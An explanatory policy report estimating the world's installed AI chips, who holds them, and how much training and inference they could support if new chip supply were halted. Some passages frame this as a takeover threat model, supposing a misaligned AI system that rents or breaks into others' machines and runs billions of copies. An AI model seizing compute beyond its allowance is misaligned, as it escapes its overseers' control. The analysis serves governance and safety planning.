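# Installed AI chips and the limits of a halt in chip supply

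## What does a halt in chip supply stop, and what does it leave running?

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors specialised for AI calculations. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. A chip supply halt would stop new AI chips from reaching data centres. Governments could impose one on manufacture, sale, export or delivery. In each case, the chips already installed would keep working for as long as they had power, cooling and maintenance.

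People are interested in such a halt largely because they worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A misaligned system needs chips to run on, so limiting chips would limit how many copies of it could work at once and how large a successor anyone could train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives misalignment and takeover by AI as the main reasons for halting AI development. It relies on control over chips, alongside limits on research, to enforce the halt.

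### What the chips do

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and running the model means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. Most of these operations do not have to wait for one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. The University of Illinois course text *AI hardware* describes this design as favoring throughput over latency. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip from which Nvidia's accelerators descend, completes a huge number of instructions over a long period but takes longer on each one. This makes it well suited to language models, though everyday apps would feel slow on it.

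An accelerator combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the die and feed it data. Advanced packaging, a separate manufacturing step, joins the two on one base. The *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, covers all three inputs because a shortage of any one can hold up the finished chip.

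Training is the process of making a model. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output falls short of what the developer wants, and adjust its parameters slightly to reduce the shortfall, repeating this for weeks. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues defines training as any process that optimises the parameters. This includes the first pass over a large dataset, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the adjustments favour whatever worked. Inference is running the finished model with its parameters fixed, which happens for every reply to a user and every step an AI agent takes.

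The same chips can usually do both training and inference, so a halt in supply cannot restrict training alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing in 2025 at roughly half research and development, which includes training, and half inference; in 2024, research and development took the larger share. A halt also cannot undo past training. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty, which concentrates on training, would need more invasive controls once somebody had trained a system able to cause catastrophe through inference alone.

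### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is not very informative. Analysts usually convert each type into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's open database *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers, which take up eight binary digits each, and "dense" means that the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros.

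Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. A slower chip counts as less than one H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, equivalent to roughly 460,000 H100e.

Definitions of an H100-equivalent vary a little. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. The choice of format seldom matters much, because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of most chips, so the ratios between chips stay about the same.

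A more serious weakness of H100e is that it compares chips by their rated arithmetic speed, while inference often depends more on how quickly memory can supply data and how quickly chips can pass it to one another. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e therefore probably understates how much the newest chips have added to the existing stock's capacity to run AI agents.

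### Stock and flow

The chips in service are a stock, and the new chips that arrive each quarter are a flow. The stock was already large when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, with more than 15 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022. The flow is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

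An example with invented round numbers shows how a halt affects the two. Suppose the world has 100 H100e in service, another 25 would arrive in the coming quarter, and deliveries would then keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that no chip wears out and that the halt stops all deliveries at once.

| Time since the halt | Stock if deliveries had continued | Stock under the halt |
|---|---|---|
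| First day | 100 | 100 |
| 3 months | 125 | 100 |
| 6 months | 156 | 100 |
| 1 year | 246 | 100 |
| 2 years | 610 | 100 |

A halt in chip supply makes no difference on the first day. After three months the stock of installed chips is a fifth smaller than it would have been, and after two years about 84% smaller, but it has not shrunk, because the halt only prevents growth. A halt can therefore obstruct a project that depends on future chips, such as a much larger training run, but on its own it does not hinder a project that the present stock can already support.

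Proposals to regulate only new chips also leave out the chips already installed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are responding to the argument defenders can make that old chips will hardly matter because new ones will soon outnumber them. Their response seems right, and it is stronger under a halt, because no new chips would arrive to outnumber the old.

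In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) separate tracking new chips from searching for hidden existing ones. They expect governments to be able to control new production because so few factories are involved. But they expect the search for existing chips to become unmanageable as the number needed for a dangerous project falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

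### The accounting

Two lines of arithmetic extend the example to a more realistic case:

*Chips in service at time t = (chips in service at the start × share still working) + late arrivals*

*Useful work = chips in service × share the AI system can use × work the software gets from each chip*

The installed base at the start of a halt is the chips that are in data centres and operational that day, which is fewer than the total ever sold. Epoch AI aims to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, even if they have not been switched on, and it does not subtract retired chips. It expects retirements to have made little difference so far because most of the stock is recent.

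Late arrivals are chips that enter service after the halt begins. They include chips that a buyer has received but not yet installed and, depending on which stage of supply is halted, chips in transit or still in production. You et al. described a probable example in January 2026. They could not confirm that Amazon was running all of the million Trainium2 chips meant for its data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, but they thought it very likely that Amazon had received them, because installation lags behind purchase. Had a halt begun that week, any of those chips not yet running would have counted as late arrivals. Adding late arrivals to a starting stock based on cumulative sales would count such chips twice.

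The share still working falls as chips fail or as owners switch off those that no longer pay for their electricity. (Late arrivals wear out too, but they are newer, and the formula ignores this.)

The share of the world's AI chips that the AI system can use is the hardest term to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI, the largest user among the five developers it studied, was about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to purposes other than frontier AI. A system would have a modest share if it were confined to its developer's data centres, and a larger one if it could rent or break into other people's machines.

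The last term, work per chip, rises when programmers find ways to train or run a model of the same quality with fewer operations.

Another invented example shows how the terms combine. Of 100 H100e in service at the start, 90 still work two years later, and 20 more have arrived late, which makes 110. An AI system that is allotted 10% of the stock throughout therefore goes from 10 H100e to 11. If better software has also doubled the work each chip does, the system does the work that 22 H100e would have done with the old software, so its useful work has more than doubled despite a complete halt in supply.

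A halt directly reduces only one of these terms, the late arrivals. It may also lower the share of chips still working, since owners can no longer buy replacements. To reduce the other terms, governments would need other measures: shutting down data centres, keeping the system off machines its developer does not own, or restricting research into better software.

### Who could stop the supply

Very few firms are involved in turning raw silicon into finished AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and combines them with memory. That memory comes mainly from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the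 American firm Micron. Nvidia's designs account for over 66% of the computing capacity in use, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI chips require fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

Because of this concentration, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could, in the worst case, halt the production of new chips entirely. They assess only whether this is technically feasible and leave aside law, commerce and sovereignty, where a real attempt would probably meet most of its resistance.

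The effect of a halt depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. If only ASML stopped selling, TSMC could keep making chips at roughly the present rate with the machines it already owns, so the halt would only limit growth in production. A halt at TSMC or the memory makers would end production once stocks of finished parts ran out. A ban on Nvidia's sales would take effect sooner but would not affect the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

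What a state can do alone depends on whether the factories are on its territory. Taiwan could stop most of the world's chip supply by itself. The United States has so far used its power to refuse chips to a particular buyer, restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 under rules it has repeatedly changed. Such restrictions redistribute chips more than they reduce the supply, because leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, so sellers can find other buyers for chips that one country may not buy. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Some chips also reach China despite the restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total,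 with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A group of states could extend export controls without ending chip production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Compliant countries would still receive chips, so the world's stock would keep growing.

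A global halt would have to include China. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A halt in chip supply could leave a similar gap, because a stop at TSMC would not directly affect the separate manufacturing chain that produces Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025.

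It is uncertain how much that chain could produce without outside help. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 800,000 chips in 2025, but note that until recently the company depended on logic dies from TSMC and on imported memory. They think the US Commerce Department's much lower figure of 200,000 may count only chips made entirely within China. If so, a halt that excluded China but cut off its imports would at first reduce Huawei's output to perhaps a quarter of its 2025 level.

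## How many AI chips does the world already have, and who holds them?

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips totalling about 20 million H100e, of which between 12 and 16 million were probably running in data centres. By the middle of 2026, total sales had probably reached about 31 million H100e. A halt in chip supply would begin with this stock already in place. All these figures come from Epoch AI or from arithmetic on its figures. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and occasional remarks by executives.

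### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by using the revenue the company reports each quarter for "Compute", the part of its data-centre business that sells GPUs and servers but not networking equipment. This revenue came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch removes the small percentage that comes from software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre sales. One quarter later, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Dividing the revenue from each model by its average price gives the estimated number of chips sold.

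The model's price estimates are its weak point because Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, and large customers get discounts. Some buyers also pay Nvidia for complete servers, so part of the revenue is for components other than GPUs. The model therefore uses price ranges, such as $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100, the flagship before the H100, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell chip sold as part of a GB200 system.

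The best evidence on price concerns Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion in total:

*$100 billion ÷ 4 million GPUs = $25,000 per GPU*

Epoch AI gets about $126 billion when it adds up Hopper revenue from Nvidia's accounts, $26 billion more than Huang's figure. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would pay for 5 million GPUs, which Huang would be unlikely to round down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would pay for 4.2 million. The model uses prices closer to $30,000: $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, falling to $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Rounding could explain some of the $26 billion gap, as could server parts, sales of a lesser chip called the L40, or Blackwell revenue wrongly assigned to Hopper.

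Huang's disclosure can also be used to check the finished model. Both columns below cover sales up to October 2025. The last row is this report's own calculation, which counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100e.

| | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3 million | 2.54 million |
| Both, in chips | 7 million | 6.8 million |
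| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million |

(Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs, because it counted the two dies in each package separately.)

The Hopper row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team adjusted its price assumptions after seeing a mismatch. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that a bug fix pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, and that the team then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the estimate back down. The Blackwell row is a better test, and the model's estimate there is about 15% below Nvidia's figure. The total number of chips is only 2% low, but total capacity is about 7% low because the undercounted Blackwell chips are more powerful. The model may undercount them because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than it assumes. In that case, the average Blackwell chip would be less powerful than assumed,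 and the error in capacity would be smaller than 7%.

Epoch AI uses the same method for AMD but has less information, because AMD reports a single data-centre revenue figure that combines AI GPUs with ordinary server processors. AMD has disclosed that AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and that the main product line passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from these two figures, then divides revenue by prices of roughly $10,000 to $15,000 for AMD's main 2024 chip.

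Google's TPUs have no public market price, so both halves of the division need reconstructing. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom's AI chip business, including networking products, took in almost exactly $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that was for custom accelerators, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for around $12 billion of it. For the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic die, the memory, the packaging and the remaining parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

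*price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If it costs $5,000 and Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $12,500, close to the model's median of $12,000. If Broadcom's margin is 50%, the price falls to $10,000, and the same spending buys a quarter more chips. The estimated number of chips also depends on the mix of TPU versions, because a TPUv7 costs Google more than four times as much as the small v5e. Google does not publish the mix, so the estimate relies heavily on conversations with experts.

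Amazon's case shows how inaccurate an estimate can be without a direct disclosure. In January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on two large campuses Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. A later version of the reasoning starts from the roughly 1 million chips running at those campuses at the end of 2025. It assumes that they held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing by both shares gives a total of about 1.9 million, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean delivered or already operating. In either case, the first estimate was too high, at about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

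For Huawei, Epoch AI compares outside analysts' estimates. Those for 2025 output of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's more advanced chip, ranged from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm). Epoch AI settled on 600,000, near the top of the range, because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail than the others. Including the older 910B, Huawei's chips added about 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's database now also includes Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose annual report implies sales of about 110,000 AI chips in 2025. Each is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, so together they come to less than 30,000 H100e.

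### How large the stock is

Epoch AI released a table of sales by chip and quarter in January 2026. Adding up its rows shows how the stock had built up by the end of September 2025:

| Period of sale | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip | Share of total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 million | 0.3 million | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2023 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 0.6 | 8% |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5.3 million | 0.6 | 32% |
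| January to September 2025 | 7.7 million | 9.7 million | 1.3 | 58% |
| Total | 19.3 million | 16.5 million | 0.9 | 100% |

The table predates the Trainium2 correction, which would lower the total by about 0.6 million H100e, to roughly 16 million. The early years are also slightly incomplete, because records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. Neither problem changes the main findings that nine-tenths of the capacity was less than two years old and that the average chip sold in 2025 was about four times as powerful as the average chip sold in 2022.

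Chip counts are also easy to confuse with H100e totals. About 19 million chips had been sold by September 2025, and about 20 million H100e by December, so a report of "20 million AI chips" could mean either. The two totals will not stay this close. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2.5 H100e per chip. Their combined capacity of 2 million H100e is more than the whole industry sold in the last quarter of 2024.

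Published totals have risen quickly, partly because newer ones include later quarters. In January 2026, Epoch AI announced a total of more than 15 million H100e, which included little of the last quarter of 2025 because most of the Nvidia and Google figures stopped around the end of October. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. It estimated that the installed base at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100e (the total sold by the end of September) if chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if they take two.

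Extending the series to mid-2026 gives about 31 million H100e by either of two methods. The first multiplies the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 by 2.6, the one-year growth in the world's 8-bit capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. This assumes that the year ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026. The second starts from the 20 million at the end of 2025 and adds new sales for each quarter. The total rose from 16 to 20 million in the last quarter of 2025, so sales that quarter were about 4 million H100e. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter, so the next two quarters would add 5.0 and 6.3 million.

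Both calculations use the same database, so their agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right but does not independently confirm the result. Because of rounding, fourth-quarter sales could have been between 3 and 5 million H100e, which would put the mid-2026 total at 28 to 35 million.

The second method also gives the installed base on later dates. Figures from March 2026 onwards are extrapolations.

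| End of | Sold since 2022 | Operational, one-quarter lag | Operational, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 20 million H100e | 16 million | 12 million |
| March 2026 | 25 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| June 2026 | 31 million | 25 million | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 39 million | 31 million | 25 million |

A halt at the start of October 2026 would therefore have begun with roughly 25 to 31 million H100e in service and another 8 to 14 million sold but not yet running. The total is more certain than the split between the two groups.

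### How fast it is growing

Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The later figure of 2.5-fold a year covers only the period since 2024, so it excludes the surge after ChatGPT's launch. The more recent rate is the better guide for a halt in 2026 or later.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth may be slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

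The stock and quarterly sales are now growing at similar rates (2.6-fold and 2.5-fold a year) because when sales grow steadily for long enough, the cumulative total grows at the same rate. At a steady 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter always accounts for about a fifth of everything sold so far. Delaying a halt by three months therefore raises the stock by about a quarter, and delaying it by a year multiplies the stock by 2.5.

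### How wrong the total could be

According to Epoch AI, most of the database's individual estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction. Precision varies a lot by company. In the January table, the estimate for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 was 541,000 chips, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. For Google's TPUv7 in the same quarter, it was 51,000 chips, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000.

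The world total is probably more accurate than a typical row. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of capacity, and its own disclosures roughly confirm the estimates for its two largest generations. If the Nvidia figures were 10% too low and all the others 50% too low, the world total would be about 23% too low. That case is pessimistic because the separate methods for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would all have to be badly wrong in the same direction.

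Past corrections have been smaller than this. The Trainium2 cut removed about 1.1 million chips, or 0.7 million H100e. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36% after concluding that Google had moved to more powerful versions sooner than Epoch first assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their capacity rose by about 0.8 million H100e. The two corrections nearly cancelled out, and each was around 4% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

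The database leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's Gaudi, and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world's capacity. Meta announced in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel missed a sales target of just $500 million for Gaudi in 2024. For the rest, Epoch AI relies partly on supply-chain analysis and partly on the reasoning that a company selling on AMD's scale would be hard to miss. The database also leaves out gaming GPUs, some of which can do small-scale AI work. These omissions make the total too low, though it is also inflated slightly because the database doesn't subtract retired chips.

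Even a large error in the estimated stock would be equivalent to moving the date of a halt by only months. At the current growth rate, the stock grows by half in a little over five months. If the true stock were 50% larger than the estimate, a halt today would leave the world with as many chips as we would expect, based on the estimate, from a halt about five months from now.

Totals from lists of AI data centres or computing clusters need more caution than totals from sales, because the lists can include sites that are planned or under construction. About 39 million H100e had been sold by September 2026, so a much higher figure for that date cannot be the total in service unless sales estimates are wrong by far more than the evidence suggests.

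### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100e, and Meta had a little over 10%, or about 2.3 million. That leaves around 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

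This concentration would help a government that wanted to restrict the existing stock as well as the supply of new chips. Orders to five American companies would cover most of the world's capacity. But the other 29% was about 6 million H100e, more than three times as much as any one AI developer was using at the time, and it was spread over many more owners.

Finding the chips would be harder than identifying the largest owners. Epoch AI's public dataset *AI data centers* lists 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI capacity, as of September 2026. The rest is at locations the dataset does not yet cover. Governments could learn of many of these from the companies that own the chips, but only if those companies are willing or obliged to answer.

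China held a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025, or around 2 million H100e, from three main sources. Smuggled chips account for about 0.66 million, and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 for about 0.71 million. Nvidia also sold weakened chips to China while export rules allowed it, amounting to about 0.38 million H100e up to September 2025, according to Epoch AI's January table. The three add up to 1.75 million, which is reasonably close to the total given how uncertain each figure is.

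The smuggling figure is the least certain of them, because the people involved have reason to hide it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. An H100 bought as part of a server typically costs about $35,000, so $3.2 billion would buy around 90,000 of them. Most of the 0.66 million would therefore have had to arrive by other routes.

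### Who uses them

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips, but their frontier AI labs have to share them with other parts of the business.

In December 2025, Epoch AI published the following estimates of use, which cover research, training and inference. The last column compares the median with an installed base of 16 million H100e.

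| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

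The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to convert this capacity into a number of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so the chips it added each year probably resemble what Nvidia sold that year. This implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, including power for servers and buildings. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis.

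The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, in which case the annual bill would understate its capacity in December.

Google and Meta are hard to assess because they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs Gemini, DeepMind's own model, for business customers, and some of the other half runs systems such as recommendation algorithms. Meta also uses large numbers of GPUs to choose the advertisements and posts people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's chips about equally between these uses and frontier AI.

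The five developers together used 38% of the world's installed base of 16 million H100e. If a longer deployment lag meant that only 12 million H100e were running, their share would have been 51%, just over half. That 51% is probably too high, because a longer lag would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the remaining chips, but says they were probably used by smaller language-model developers and for openly available models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems.

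Developers' models also run on chips that these estimates leave out. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not control. Including that capacity might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's total would rise by a similar proportion. So a leading model could already be running on a good deal of hardware outside its developer's control, even before any AI system broke into other people's computers.

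The distribution of chips has also changed since December 2025. In the first half of 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of Anthropic's estimated use at the end of 2025. Because the deal required no new chips, a supply halt would not have prevented it.

The leading developers' share of the stock is also growing. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI takes to imply another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, or 18% of an installed base of 39 million. A later halt would therefore leave a leading developer with more capacity and a larger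 share of the world's total. In this projection, delaying the halt from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 would roughly quadruple the capacity OpenAI could keep using.

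## How much could an AI system compute on the chips already installed?

A single large data centre could repeat the training of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, in about ten hours. All the chips in service at the end of 2025 could do it in under half an hour if they could work as one machine, but they can't. Running a finished model takes far less hardware. Two of Nvidia's newest chips, or one server of older ones, can hold a model about as capable as the best models of mid-2025.

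### From chips to training runs

An H100 can perform about 2×10¹⁵ (two quadrillion) dense 8-bit operations a second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, lists the chip at roughly 15,800 TPP. TPP, a measure used in US export rules, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so 15,800 TPP at 8 bits is 1,975 trillion operations a second.

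Training runs never reach this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Dean assumes 40% utilisation, which leaves about 8×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100e.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶, which made it the largest known run when Epoch compiled the figure. The time a run takes is then:

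*training time = total operations ÷ (number of H100e × 8×10¹⁴ per second)*

| Hardware | H100e | Run of GPT-4's size | Run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers with eight H100s each | 32 | 25 years | 620 years |
| Amazon's New Carlisle data centre | 700,000 | 10 hours | 10 days |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 4 hours | 4 days |
| Installed base, end of 2025 | 16 million | 26 minutes | 11 hours |

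Training in a 16-bit format would double all the times in the table. But the installed base had roughly doubled again by October 2026, which would halve the times in the last row.

As a check, the same arithmetic gives about 80 days for the hardware OpenAI used for GPT-4, which *Slowdown After 2028* describes as roughly 24,000 A100s working in 16-bit. That is a believable length for a training run. The table still underestimates how long it would take to produce a new model, because the final run is only part of the work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments.

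### Why scattered chips don't add up

The last two rows of the table treat chips in many different buildings as one computer. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through its own share of the examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups must then combine their results before any of them can start the next step, so the slowest chip and the slowest connection limit the speed of the whole run.

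Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and each adjustment takes up two bytes, so every step produces 2 terabytes of adjustments. Sending them over a 1-gigabit-per-second office connection takes about four and a half hours, so communication alone would take about 50 years for a run of 100,000 steps. A dedicated line of 100 gigabits per second would cut this to about six months.

Data centres avoid the problem with much faster connections between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* notes that many of these connections are proprietary, such as Nvidia's NVLink and Google's equivalent for TPUs. An AI system that got hold of both Nvidia chips and TPUs would therefore have to connect them over a slower, general-purpose network, even if they were in the same building.

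Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the adjustments, or by letting each site work alone for many steps before sharing them, though the model may then learn less from each operation. Distance is less of a problem for reinforcement learning, because much of the computing is inference, in which the model attempts tasks. Separate sites can run these attempts independently and send back only the results.

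None of this matters much for a run of Grok 4's size, which one large site can do in under two weeks, but it does limit bigger runs. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. In nine months, New Carlisle could perform about 1.3×10²⁸ operations, 27 times as many as Grok 4 needed. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a lower estimate for a similar site. It projects that the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for Abilene, Texas, will be enough for a run of about 4×10²⁷ operations, eight times Grok 4's total.

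If all the AI chips installed as of 2025 could be used together, they would perform 3×10²⁹ operations in nine months, more than the 2×10²⁹ that Epoch AI expected to be feasible for a single run by 2030. A halt in chip supply would still allow runs perhaps ten or twenty times larger than Grok 4's. Going beyond that would require either new chips in one place or much better ways of training across sites. Runs might also last longer than nine months under a halt, because one reason to keep them short is that a developer who waits can start on better chips, and a halt would remove that option.

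### An upper bound on copies

Inference is much easier to distribute, because two copies of a model can work on different tasks without exchanging anything. A copy here means one stream of output, such as one agent working on one problem. Many copies can share one set of weights on the same machine.

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter it uses. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this to Kimi K2.6, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, so each token requires about 64 billion operations. One H100e at its peak could therefore process 31,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest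 speed users find acceptable, and at that speed one H100e could run about 890 copies of the model at once.

On this basis, OpenAI's fleet could run 1.6 billion copies and the installed base could run 14 billion, well over one for every person alive. These numbers are far too high, because arithmetic rarely limits a chip that is generating text.

To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A busy system running Kimi K2.6 with four bits per parameter has to read all 500 gigabytes of them. The chip also has to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess everything it has already read. All the copies of the model on a machine can share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text that copy is working on (its context). Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes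 per token, based on Epoch AI's figures. That comes to 280 megabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000, which a long coding session can easily reach.

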